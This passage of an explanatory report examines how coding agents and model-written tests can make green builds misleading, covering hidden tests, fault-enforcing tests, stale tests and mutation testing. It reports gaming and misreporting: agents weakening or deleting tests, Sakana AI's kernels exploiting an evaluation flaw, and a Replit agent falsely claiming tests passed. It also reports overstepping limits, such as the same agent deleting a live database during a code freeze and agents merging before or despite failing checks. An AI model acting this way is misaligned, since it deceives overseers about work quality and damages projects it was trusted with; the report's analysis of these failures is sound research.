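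Tests covered error handling least, missing 81 percent of the new Python lines that catch errors and 86 percent of the Java ones, though there were only 43 such lines in Java. Faults in these lines can go unnoticed until a disk fills up or a payment service stops responding. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares agents by reviewing their work, reports a related weakness in a newer model, GPT-5.5. Its reviews penalised GPT-5.5 more often than Claude Opus 4.7 for checks that did not cover the changed branches of the code.

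None of this shows that agents test worse than people. Dipongkor and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison, and Milanese and colleagues detected no difference between agents and people in how well tests covered production changes. The sample also includes only projects the researchers could build, and the Java ones were smaller than usual.

Poor coverage can make a green build as unreliable as gaming can. Suppose, in the invented example, that the tests catch 80 percent of faults in the lines they run, but run only 27 percent of the changed lines. If faults are spread evenly, the tests catch about 22 percent of all faults, and 16.4 percent of green builds are faulty before any gaming. If the agent then games the tests on half of the faulty changes, the share rises only to 18.2 percent. A Python project with coverage this low has more to gain from writing tests than from checking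 for gaming. Gaming does more harm in a well-tested project, where a green build would otherwise be good evidence that the code works.

### Tests that the agent can't see

A team can recover part of the signal by keeping some tests where the agent cannot read or edit them. In the shop, a hidden test that checks for a result of $79 for a 30 kg parcel would expose both the special-cased function and the missing surcharge.

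*SpecBench* (2026) shows how much hidden tests that combine a program's features can add to visible tests that check them one at a time. For a database, the visible tests might check filtering, joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test uses all three in one query. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew as the tasks became more complex.

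*SpecBench* calls this difference the reward hacking gap, but that name is too strong. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that code can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without gaming anything, since it may just be wrong. The team should reject the code in either case, so the distinction hardly matters for the decision to merge.

In the invented example with 100 gamed changes, hidden tests that caught half of the 120 faulty green changes would lower the faulty share from 13.0 to 7.0 percent.

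Someone other than the agent has to write these tests and work out the right answers. For FrontierCode, maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. That included scoring rules, several trial solutions and rounds of review, so an ordinary team would need far less time. The figure still gives an idea of how much work a thorough check takes.

Hidden tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to validate one particular change. A test may require a function name or an error message that the agent could not have known. If hidden tests wrongly rejected 5 percent of the 800 correct changes in the example, the team would have 40 false alarms to investigate alongside 60 real faults. Lu and colleagues deal with this by having a language model adapt the tests to each solution, which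 means trusting another model to edit the tests.

Hiding the tests also deprives the agent of useful feedback. Without access to the tests, the agents in *Building to the Test* left out between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. But if a team passes the failures back to the agent, the tests soon stop working as hidden tests. The agents in that paper never saw more than test names and results, and that was enough for them to build for the demo page. A team could report failures from one set of tests and reserve another for the final decision, though it would then have two sets to maintain.

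Even hidden tests check only what their writers thought to test. The agent couldn't see the tests in METR's first review, and the four pull requests that passed them still needed more work.

Some checks need no tests beyond the agent's own. FrontierCode runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes both before and after a fix doesn't detect the problem. This exposes empty tests but not wrong expected values. For example, a `test_heavy` that wrongly expects $54 would satisfy the check because it would fail on old code that charged $69.

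A team can also run the original tests on the new code, as *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* did. The special-cased function would still pass, but the original `test_heavy` would fail, and someone would have to decide whether the price had really changed.

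## What happens when the test suite accepts a bug as correct?

The weakened `test_heavy` in the shop's repository is fault-enforcing because it passes only while the surcharge is missing. A test like this hides the bug until someone fixes it, then fails on the corrected code.

Nobody seems to have followed gamed tests through a project's later history. The closest evidence is a simulation in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026). Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis planted faults in three real projects, had a language model write tests for the faulty code, and checked what those tests did as the projects changed, though the model was not trying to cheat.

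### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with 145 merged pull requests: 50 from SciPy, a library for scientific computing, 50 from Qiskit, IBM's framework for quantum computing, and 45 from pandas, a data-analysis library. They picked pull requests whose new lines the existing tests did not fully cover, because a developer would want more tests there. The experiment had five stages.

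1. They made 60,780 mutants by introducing one small fault at a time into the functions that each pull request had changed, or into other methods of the same class. In the shipping function, a typical mutant would turn `kg > 20` into `kg < 20` or change the 15 to another number.
2. They ran the project's own tests on each mutant and discarded the ones that made a test fail, because a team would have noticed those faults before merging. The existing tests caught 59 percent of the testable mutants in SciPy, 54 percent in Qiskit and only 16 percent in pandas.
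3. Some of the remaining mutants behave exactly like the original code and so contain no fault. To filter these out, the researchers showed a model the original and the mutated function and gave it eight attempts to write a test that passed on the first and failed on the second. They kept the 17,538 mutants for which it succeeded.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then wrote tests as if for a developer with a new pull request. It saw the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and ran the changed lines.
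5. They ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

The same model appears to have done stages 3 and 4. If so, it was able to write a test that caught each of these faults when it could see the correct function.

Stage 5 has four possible outcomes. The examples in this table assume that the shop's function omits the surcharge.

| Outcome | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Example |
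|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | `shipping_cost(25) == 69` |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | `shipping_cost(25) == 54` |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | `shipping_cost(5) == 14` |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | `shipping_cost(25) == 60` |

### How many tests enforced the fault

| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
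| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. The rates are uncertain because they vary so much between pull requests (the 95 percent interval for SciPy runs from 8 to 26 percent), but fault-enforcing tests were more common in all three projects.

In one example, from SciPy's pull request 20284, a planted fault inverts the check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raises an error. Claude wrote a test that requires this call to raise an error. The test passes on the faulty code and will fail when someone corrects the check.

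A reviewer might have caught this one, since functions don't usually fail when called in the simplest way. Between 37 and 57 percent of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, versus 3 to 9 percent of the fault-revealing ones, so a new test that requires an error from an ordinary call is worth checking closely. But even excluding tests that expect errors, fault-enforcing tests were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

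### How far these rates apply to real projects

The rates apply to tests written for code that already has a fault the project's tests miss. Most pull requests presumably have no such fault. If one in ten had one (an invented figure), between 0.8 and 1.7 percent of all generated tests would enforce a fault.

How these tools accept tests also explains part of the result. They normally keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given, so a test that reveals a fault never gets into the suite. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that still failed after six turns, but only to count them. Among the tests that a normal tool would have kept, 21 percent were fault-enforcing in SciPy, 11 percent in Qiskit and 29 percent in pandas.

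A model can cause this damage without intending to game the tests. If a tool has a model revise a test until it passes, and the code is wrong, the model can succeed only by writing a test that misses the bug or one that requires it. This practice is common. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, reviewed 178 publications and found that feedback from running the tests helps make them executable but has varying effects on whether they expect the right answer.

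The planted faults are small slips, such as a flipped comparison or a changed constant. The researchers looked at the tests that had revealed faults and found that many of those faults were obvious and unrealistic, so they consider the share of tests that revealed faults optimistic. Real bugs often come from a misread requirement, and the resulting code can look sensible. But a real developer can usually give the model a bug report or a description of the change, and in this experiment the model had only code.

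Claude Haiku 4.5 is also far from the strongest model available. A stronger one might notice that a default call shouldn't fail, but the researchers suspect that stronger models could do worse, because they are better at following the instruction to make the test pass. They did not try any. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) offers some support for their suspicion. Its "misguided" tests are the same as fault-enforcing ones, and reasoning models tended to write more of them when given buggy code.

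Finally, nobody in the experiment reviewed the tests. This is realistic for some projects, since many agent PRs merge without human review, but a careful reviewer with the specification would presumably stop some of the tests that accept bugs.

### Whether later changes expose the fault

Charoosaei and colleagues next followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and the test that enforced it. At every later pull request in the project's history, they planted the same fault in the newer code and ran the test again. They dropped a pair from the study if a developer had rewritten the code so that the fault no longer fitted anywhere.

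| Result by the end of the history | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test still enforced the fault | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| A developer had rewritten the faulty code | 14.3% | 17.2% | 8.7% |
| The test had come to detect the fault | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| One of the project's own tests had caught the fault at some point | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The first row is less surprising given that a test expecting $54 keeps passing as long as the function returns $54, and that nobody in the simulation was trying to fix anything. The more informative result is how rarely ordinary development changed the faulty code.

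The last row overlaps with the others because the researchers kept tracking a fault after one of the project's own tests had caught it. In a real project, a developer who saw that test fail would probably have investigated, so over a third of the SciPy faults might have been discovered. In Qiskit and pandas, the projects' tests would have missed more than nine in ten faults throughout the period.

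### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The percentages in the table combine faults with long and short histories. The researchers could follow a fault from an early pull request through as many as 49 later ones, but a fault from a late pull request through only a few. So they also used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when patients join a trial at different times and some leave before it ends.

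At each step, the method takes the number of cases still under observation (*n*) and the number that end at that step (*d*), and calculates the share that survive, 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated survival up to that point:

*S* = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

Suppose you follow 100 tests and 10 of them leave because their history runs out. If 9 of the remaining 90 then end, survival falls to 90 percent. If 31 more leave and 5 of the remaining 50 end, survival falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Tests that leave early still count until their history runs out.

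This study follows each fault until the test begins to detect it. That never happened in SciPy or Qiskit, so the estimated share of faults still undetected stays at 100 percent. In pandas, it drops to 99.5 percent after two or three pull requests and then stays there. The drop comes from seven faults that crashed the program after a developer changed the surrounding code. Five of these faults had replaced the name of a required package with an empty string, which did no visible harm until a rewritten function tried to import every package on the list.

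Charoosaei and colleagues conclude that fault-enforcing tests persist "practically indefinitely". That goes beyond their data, because they followed no pair for more than 14 months, and the median follow-up was four to nine months, depending on the project. Their estimate also treats a fault that disappears in a rewrite as a case that left the study early. It therefore measures whether a test ever starts to detect its fault, and does not measure how long a bug stays in the product.

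### Several faults at once

A project could collect many such tests over the years. To simulate this, the researchers stepped through each project's history. At each pull request where a fault was available, they added one chosen at random, along with the test that enforced it, up to a limit of one fault per source file. They ran this simulation 246 times. The average run covered 22 to 26 pull requests, depending on the project, and ended with 10 to 13 faults in the code at once. The longest runs reached 21 to 24 faults.

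Despite their number, the faults rarely interfered with each other. One fault broke a test that enforced another in only 55 of 44,974 checks. At the end of the runs, between 83 and 92 percent of the faults still had a working test that enforced them. The projects' own tests caught at least 14 to 30 percent of the faults, and at most 34 to 57 percent if you include failures that appeared only when all the faults were present.

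The researchers describe this as a deliberately adverse stress test. They added faults as often as they could, so the totals don't indicate how quickly a real project would accumulate them. And if three of a dozen faults made a project's tests fail, the team would probably look for more. The experiment does suggest that the tests won't expose each other's faults without outside help.

Such help may be scarce. Agent-supported pull requests modify existing tests less often than human ones. Sawada and colleagues, cited by Milanese and colleagues, found that agent-generated files get less frequent maintenance than human-written code, and that people do most of that maintenance.

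### The day of the fix

Eventually a programmer at the shop finds the missing surcharge and puts it back. The build fails, and the log shows that `test_heavy` expected 54 and got 69. She can't tell from the message whether the test or her fix is wrong. She has reason to trust the test, which has a sensible name and has passed for months, over a change she made an hour ago.

If she trusts the test, she will take the surcharge out again. If she checks the price list, she will change the test's expected value from 54 to 69. She could also delete the test. The fix would then pass, but no test would catch a later change that removed the surcharge.

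The project's history might help her. If an agent weakened an existing test, she can find the change from 69 to 54 and ask who approved it. If a model wrote the test from faulty code, there is no earlier value to find, so an honest mistake can be harder to fix than a gamed test.

If an agent is given the fix, the shop's precautions against gaming could backfire. An agent forbidden to edit tests can only make them pass by leaving the surcharge out. If the agent may edit tests, the correct repair looks much like test weakening, because it changes an expected value to match what the code now returns. Both the agent and whoever reviews its work need access to the price list.

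None of these studies measured how long developers spend on such conflicts or how often they make the wrong choice. There is indirect evidence of how common the conflicts were before coding agents. Levin and Yehudai (2017), whom Milanese and colleagues cite, found that in half of the 61 open-source Java projects they studied, fewer than a quarter of the commits that fixed bugs also touched tests. A fix that conflicts with a fault-enforcing test normally has to change that test, so most fixes in those projects probably didn't conflict with one, unless developers repaired the tests in separate commits. There doesn't seem to be a similar count for projects that use coding agents.

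### Why the tests inherit the fault

When a model's main source of information is the code, it tends to treat the code's behaviour as correct. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested four older models on code from 24 Java projects and found that the models mostly captured the program's actual behaviour. They did better when the tests had meaningful names, which suggests that they also use other clues to the programmer's intention.

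Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much the order of coding and testing matters. They had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, solve small programming tasks from three benchmarks. For each task, they considered only faulty solutions that gave wrong answers in at most half of the benchmark's tests and kept the one that failed the fewest, so the faults were relatively hard to find.

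The models then wrote tests in two ways. In one, a model received only the task description in a fresh conversation. In the other, it wrote tests in the same conversation in which it had produced the faulty code, as when a developer asks an agent for a function and then for its tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct solution. The detection rate was 25 percent when the model had only the description and about 14 percent when the faulty code was already in the conversation.

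In the shop example, an agent that has just written a function that omits the surcharge is more likely to write a test that expects $54. A fresh session that sees only the price list has a better chance of writing one that expects $69.

In further trials that used fresh conversations, models that had both the description and the faulty code did barely better than those that had only the code. Having them summarise the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests didn't help much. Neither the number of tests nor coverage, which was above 90 percent in almost every condition, explains the gap. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer of the faults but detected more of them. Konstantinou and colleagues think the difference probably lies in the expected values, although they did not measure those directly.

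Giving the model even a vague description worked better than showing it the code, but tests written from a good description still missed three quarters of the faults.

Papadakis is an author of all three studies, including the one on SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, so they aren't fully independent confirmation. However, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* supports the same conclusion. When models wrote tests from buggy code, only 2.98 percent of the tests failed on the bug and passed on the fix.

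### Tests that pass because they no longer check anything

Suppose an agent has loosened `test_heavy` so that it accepts any price above zero, and the shop then raises its surcharge from $15 to $20. The test passes both before and after the change, so nothing prompts anyone to update the test.

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a test stale if it still passes after a change but doesn't properly check the new behaviour. In one example, the developers of jsoup, a Java library that reads and writes HTML, changed how the library indents its output. The `unwrap()` test removed all line breaks before comparing the results, so it passed both before and after the change. The developers later rewrote it to compare the formatted text.

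The researchers collected 314 changes like this from 10 Java projects and removed the developers' updates to the tests. They then told coding agents, running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, that the code had changed and the tests might be out of date. The agents had to work out which tests to change.

The score, called F1, combines the share of the developers' test changes that the agent found with the share of the agent's changes that the developers had also made. Agents averaged about 60 percent on tests that failed after the change but only 36 percent on stale ones. They found 42 percent of the stale tests, while a crude search for every test that used the changed code found 59 percent but also produced tens of thousands of false alarms across the benchmark.

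The scoring may be a little harsh, because an agent gets no credit for a sensible update that the developers didn't make. But the gap between failing and stale tests makes sense, because the agents ran the tests and repaired whatever failed, and stale tests still passed. The agents also knew that the tests might need attention, which an agent with an ordinary task might not know.

### A study in which the model's tests did better

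*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's tests detected 69 percent of 29 real bugs from Python projects, while human-written tests detected 17.2 percent. This seems to contradict the other studies, but the model had very different information.

The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote its tests with access to a description of the bug and the change that fixed it. The human tests came from the projects, whose developers had written them before the bug was discovered or without reference to it. In one published example, from the video downloader youtube-dl, the model's test contains a comment explaining what is wrong with the buggy version.

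The human tests were at a further disadvantage because bugs that a project's tests catch immediately rarely reach a release or end up in a collection of historical bugs. A low score for older tests is therefore partly a result of how such collections are compiled.

Vathana and colleagues acknowledge the difference in information and don't claim that models are better testers in general. They recommend having a model write a test when a developer fixes a bug, because the correct behaviour is known by then. In the shop, a good time to ask for a test of the surcharge would be when a developer restores it.

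In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) took tests that had exposed 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions, and asked two older models to fill them in. The models wrote assertions that failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code in 40 to 54 percent of cases. They did best when they could see the whole buggy class, so faulty code doesn't always mislead a model. But the tests already contained the inputs that triggered the bugs, and finding those is often much of the work of writing a test.

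| What the model had when it wrote the test | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The old code and the faulty code | Charoosaei and colleagues | 2.4–4.8% of tests revealed the fault |
| A task description and its own faulty code | Konstantinou and colleagues | About 14% of faults detected |
| A task description only | Konstantinou and colleagues | 25% of faults detected |
| An input known to trigger the bug, in some cases with the faulty code | Bodicoat and colleagues | 40–54% of attempts succeeded |
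| The fix and a description of the bug | Vathana and colleagues | 69% of bugs detected |

The studies used different models and faults, so their exact figures aren't comparable. Still, the order is roughly what you would expect if the main difficulty is knowing the right answer. An agent that takes its expected values from faulty code it has just written is near the top of the table.

### Mutation testing and its cost

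Coverage is little help in finding these problems, because a test can run a line without checking its result. Vathana and colleagues recommend adding mutation testing to CI. A tool makes copies of the product code, called mutants, each with a small deliberate change, and runs the test suite on each one. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

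Mutation testing works well against some kinds of test weakening. Suppose the shop's function is correct but `test_heavy` accepts any price above zero. If the tool changes the surcharge from 15 to 16, every test still passes, and the surviving mutant points to a line that no test checks properly. Mutation testing exposes a skipped or deleted test in the same way. It can also raise suspicion about special-cased code. The special-cased shipping function ends with `return 0`, and the tool can change that to `return 1` without making any test fail.

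But mutation testing can't detect a precise test with the wrong expected value. In the version where the agent changed 69 to 54, the function's only line is `return 4 + 2 * kg`. If the tool changes either number or either operator, at least one of the three tests fails, so the mutation score is 100 percent. The shop still undercharges for every heavy parcel, but the score doesn't reflect this because it measures whether the tests fail when the current code is changed, not whether that code is correct.

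*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage and mutation scores correlate strongly with bug detection when models write the tests from correct code. It warns that models given buggy code may write tests that assert the buggy behaviour.

Charoosaei and colleagues mutated only the code around each change and still produced an average of 419 mutants per pull request. If the relevant tests take 10 seconds to run, testing every mutant takes about 70 minutes of computing time. To finish sooner, a team can run the mutants in parallel or test only a sample. At Meta, Harman and colleagues generate mutants only for specific kinds of problem.

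Sorting the surviving mutants takes more effort. In the same experiment, an average of 217 mutants per pull request survived the project's tests, although the number would be lower for pull requests with better coverage. For about 97 of these, the model failed in eight attempts to write a test that distinguished the mutant from the original. Some were probably difficult to detect, and others were equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. If the shop rounds weights to whole kilograms, for example, `kg > 20` and `kg >= 21` always give the same price. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so someone may spend time looking for a test that can't exist.

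A team could have a model write tests for the remaining survivors, but this can recreate the original problem. Suppose the surcharge is missing and the model adds a test for a 30 kg parcel. If the model takes the expected price from the current code, the test will require the faulty price of $64. The model should work from the price list instead. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that a written specification improved fault detection but did not make the tests reliable, so a person would still have to check that the test expects $79.

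## What have developers reported from their own codebases?

Developers' accounts of their own projects are the best source on what goes wrong in a working project, which experiments with planted faults can't show. These accounts usually have no outside confirmation, and few describe test gaming. More often, they describe an agent that ignored the tests, wrote poor ones or misreported the results.

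### Merging before the checks had started

AI agents built almost all of Zabriskie, a social app for live music fans. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) describes what happened when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote both the app and its tests.

According to Meiklejohn, GitHub takes a few seconds to register the automated checks on a new pull request, and the merge button works in the meantime. Claude would push its changes, open a pull request and merge it during those few seconds. The checks then ran on code that was already in the main branch, and some of them failed. He noticed because merged pull requests showed no checks. He doesn't say how many pull requests were merged this way, how long this went on, or whether any broke the app.

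His own explanation is that Claude learned to exploit the gap, but an agent that merges as soon as it can would leave the same history. A mistake in the project's settings for required checks could also be responsible.

In this case the agent didn't wait for the test results, which isn't test gaming because it didn't force any test to pass. Faulty code can reach the main branch either way, but a skipped check is much easier to find afterwards. A short script can list every pull request that merged before its checks finished, whereas a weakened test leaves a green build that looks like any other.

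Meiklejohn complains mainly about what the tests covered. By March, Claude had written 154 end-to-end tests, which operate the app through a browser as a user would. Of these, 33 covered tour crews and 25 covered song battles, but none submitted a post, which is what people open the app to do. The 11 tests in `post.spec.ts` checked only that pages appeared. When other tests needed a post to like or bookmark, a helper function created one by calling the server directly, so those tests never used the posting form either.

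The project's instructions required Claude to write a test for every new behaviour that users would see. In the two weeks after this rule was added, Claude wrote 113 tests, again with none for posting. Meiklejohn thinks Claude tests whatever it has just built, and it had built posting weeks earlier. Claude arguably followed the rule, since posting was no longer new. This was careless testing, and the growing number of tests hid it. The missing posting tests began to matter when Claude had to add login checks to more than 25 server routes it had left open to anyone. The change broke several things, and there was no test to show whether posting still worked.

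By then Meiklejohn didn't trust the tests, so he asked Claude to measure their coverage. The tests ran 42 percent of the server's request-handling code and never called 263 functions. But Claude had put part of the measuring tool into the production server, which then crashed on startup unless it was compiled in a special mode, and the site went down. The three-line fix took less than a minute once he understood the cause, though he then had to wait for his hosting service to redeploy the app. Starting a normal build of the server once would have exposed the fault.

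He counts 202 fixes among the project's 833 commits and attributes them to Claude's mistakes. There must have been fewer separate bugs, because some fixes repaired tests and others were repeated attempts at the same problem, such as two identical commits in a row to repair the deployment.

### A night of failing tests

Three months later the same project had the opposite problem, with builds failing for reasons unrelated to the changes they were testing. In *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a night in June when he wanted to merge about a dozen pull requests before bed. OpenAI's agent Codex did most of the work. Of 168 CI runs, 49 failed and ten were cancelled.

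The tests shared one set of sample data, including a single user called `e2etester` that about half the suite borrowed. A change to the data or the database for one feature could therefore break the tests for another:

| What an agent had written | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| A database update for a birthday feature | It expected a particular user, who didn't exist in a fresh test database |
| A test of users' concert statistics, which signed `e2etester` up for a show | A test of show recaps failed because it expected exactly one person at that show |
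| A new rule for what makes a song unique | The sample data still used the old rule, so songs were missing and several unrelated pull requests failed |

Meiklejohn doesn't think any single agent did something unreasonable. An agent that needs a user for its test will reuse an existing one because that is the quickest way to make the test pass, and no agent was responsible for the sample data as a whole. He reviewed the changes one feature at a time and blames himself for missing the pattern. The decay came from small shortcuts, not from gaming the tests. The statistics test and the recap test each checked a real behaviour, and each would have worked with its own data.

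The CI setup increased the work caused by every mistake. Each run split the browser tests into eight parallel groups, and each group rebuilt the database by replaying more than 900 updates. When the sample data broke, it affected every open pull request. An agent would investigate the failure on one branch and patch the symptom, and another agent would start again on the next branch.

That night's CI runs used about $180 of a $200 allowance. Failed and cancelled runs account for only about $60 of that by running time, but Meiklejohn argues that most of the rest was also waste, since many of the successful runs were needed only because earlier ones had failed. He estimates that the agents used between 1.7 and 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on diagnosis and repairs. The estimate is rough because his records don't link token use to particular failures. He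 also upgraded from a $100 to a $200 Codex plan during the night.

Meanwhile, an agent tried to speed up the tests by building the database once and copying it to all eight groups. The first attempt was abandoned after 19 minutes. The second kept failing because some old updates had never worked from a clean start, and the project's usual tool had been skipping the errors. Preparing the copy also took about 11 minutes, while a whole CI run had previously taken about 13.

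At 2:51 a.m. the agent merged this second attempt, even though the attempt's own check was failing and Meiklejohn had already identified it as broken. The failure was real, but after a night of false alarms the project had temporarily relaxed the rules that would have blocked the merge, in order to clear the queue. Another pull request reversed the merge a minute later. If a test suite often fails for no good reason, a team may stop acting on its failures, and faulty code can then get through without gaming the tests.

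Meiklejohn has since added a register of shared test data and a check that detects server-interface tests that don't verify anything. In a later post, *The Quickest Path to a Diff*, he describes how the app still failed at the Red Rocks concert venue while its health checks kept passing. He found no fault in any individual line of code and blames the way the parts worked together.

### Andrew Ng's list

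Other accounts are much shorter. In an undated letter to readers, *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng lists problems his teams have had with coding agents. In one case, plainly test gaming, an agent changed test code to make the tests easier to pass. Ng gives this a single line and doesn't say what the test was for, how anyone noticed, or whether the change was merged.

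Ng also mentions numerous bugs that agents introduced, including subtle ones in infrastructure that took people weeks to find. He doesn't say that gamed tests hid them. He attributes slow discoveries to where the bug sits. Someone will notice immediately if a web page looks wrong, but a bug in a component that other code builds on may surface only weeks or months later, when nobody remembers writing it. In the shop, a misspelt label on the checkout page would last a day, while a wrong price from `shipping_cost` could spread to invoices, refunds and sales reports before anyone traced it back.

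Another agent in Ng's account made password resets easier in order to simplify development, and the resulting security loophole reached the production system. He presents it as a shortcut that should have stayed on the developers' machines. He doesn't mention any test that should have caught the loophole or say whether anyone exploited it. The last agent on his list deleted all of a project's code, which did little harm because the team had a copy on GitHub.

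Ng remains enthusiastic about agents and recommends having them write rigorous tests for infrastructure. This makes sense if the agent knows what the code should do. If it has only the code to work from, the experiments by Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that some of the new tests will treat buggy behavior as correct.

### Agents that went after the tests

In *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), a developer named Jesse recalls asking his agent why it had tried to delete them. The agent replied, in his paraphrase, that it was getting anxious about failing tests, and that tests can't fail if there aren't any. His instructions had made the agent responsible for every test and had said that a single failing test meant the project had failed.

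This was an attempt at the crudest form of test weakening, and he caught it. The agent's explanation is less reliable than his report of what happened. He no longer has the logs, and an agent produces an account of its motives after the fact, so the account may have little to do with what caused the behaviour. Still, an instruction to avoid failures at all costs could plausibly make deletion more likely.

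He decided not to block all edits to test files because he thought that would do more harm than good. Instead, he added a line to the instructions saying that the only thing worse than a failing test is a reduction in test coverage. He reports that the problem never came back. The deletions may well have stopped, but the new line doesn't discourage less obvious ways of weakening tests that leave coverage unchanged, such as the edit to `test_heavy`.

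Art+Logic's *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Human Experts* (2026) reports a case closer to a masked bug, in which an agent quietly steered the author's protected tests away from a bug involving money. If "protected" means that the agent couldn't edit the tests, then locking them didn't solve the problem. Art+Logic is a software company, and the article argues that better agents will increase the demand for senior engineers, so the company has a commercial reason to tell this story. The story may still be true, but I would want to see the code before relying on it.

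Some developers guard against this by changing what they review. David MacIver (2026) had Claude write some Rust macros (code that generates other code) and admits he doesn't fully understand the result. He went through the ways it could go wrong and made sure there were tests for them. He and his colleagues review tests at least as thoroughly as the code itself, and they require 100 percent coverage. The review is probably more valuable than the coverage requirement, because a person who reads the tests closely might notice a changed price.

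### Sakana AI's fast kernels

The best-documented case of gaming here involves code that a research company published rather than merged into a product. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The system took operations from PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, and searched for faster versions. Each new kernel had to match PyTorch's output on a benchmark called KernelBench before the system tried to make it faster.

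Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the system succeeded, and speedups of 50 times or more on a few operations. In its publicity, Sakana AI made the bolder claim of 10 to 100 times for common operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The company also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, and suggested that others could use them to train models.

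A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a trick that is probably similar. The kernel does nothing, and the evaluation code then reads its "output" from memory that still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation.

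The paper is dated 20 February, and by 24 February Sakana had issued a correction and an apology. It took an outsider to find the gaming, although Sakana had looked for such cheating before publishing. According to Halfacree's original article, the company had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from a previous PyTorch run. According to the amended paper, the team also checked its best kernels for accuracy and for exploitative code.

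The size of the correction is less clear. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which quotes a Nikkei Asia headline, Ha expects the true gains to be closer to 10 to 100 percent. In September, Sakana published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, by Lange, Sun and colleagues. They ran an updated system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws. This was a new run, so it doesn't show how many of the February kernels gamed their tests.

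The excluded tasks also include some with valid kernels. In one, the new kernel was 51 times as fast because the PyTorch version it was compared with was needlessly slow. In another, the last steps applied softmax to a single number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so a list with one number always gives 1. The kernel used a fixed value of 1 for that step and ran almost 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The answer is right for every input to that task, although the fixed value looks like special-casing. The kernel would give wrong answers if a programmer reused it in a network where the list had two numbers.

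A year after the correction, other researchers using the released kernels still couldn't rely on the "correct" label. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its results with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, its researchers took the fastest kernel marked as correct, reviewed it for gaming, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

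### A false report that the tests had passed

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform, and posting about it daily. On 17 July, the eighth day of the project, he complained in a post quoted by TechTarget that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and lying about a unit test. The agent then deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and that the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission.

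California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Lemkin as claiming that the agent had also said the unit tests passed when they hadn't. He says he found out when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain. The deception he describes therefore lasted days at most.

This case is famous for the deleted database, but the claim about the tests is more relevant here, though it is only a claim. Lemkin says the agent falsely reported the test results. These press accounts don't show that it edited a test or special-cased any code. False reporting is a different failure from test gaming and is much easier to fix, because an independent CI system can run the tests and display the results, so developers don't have to rely on the agent's summary.

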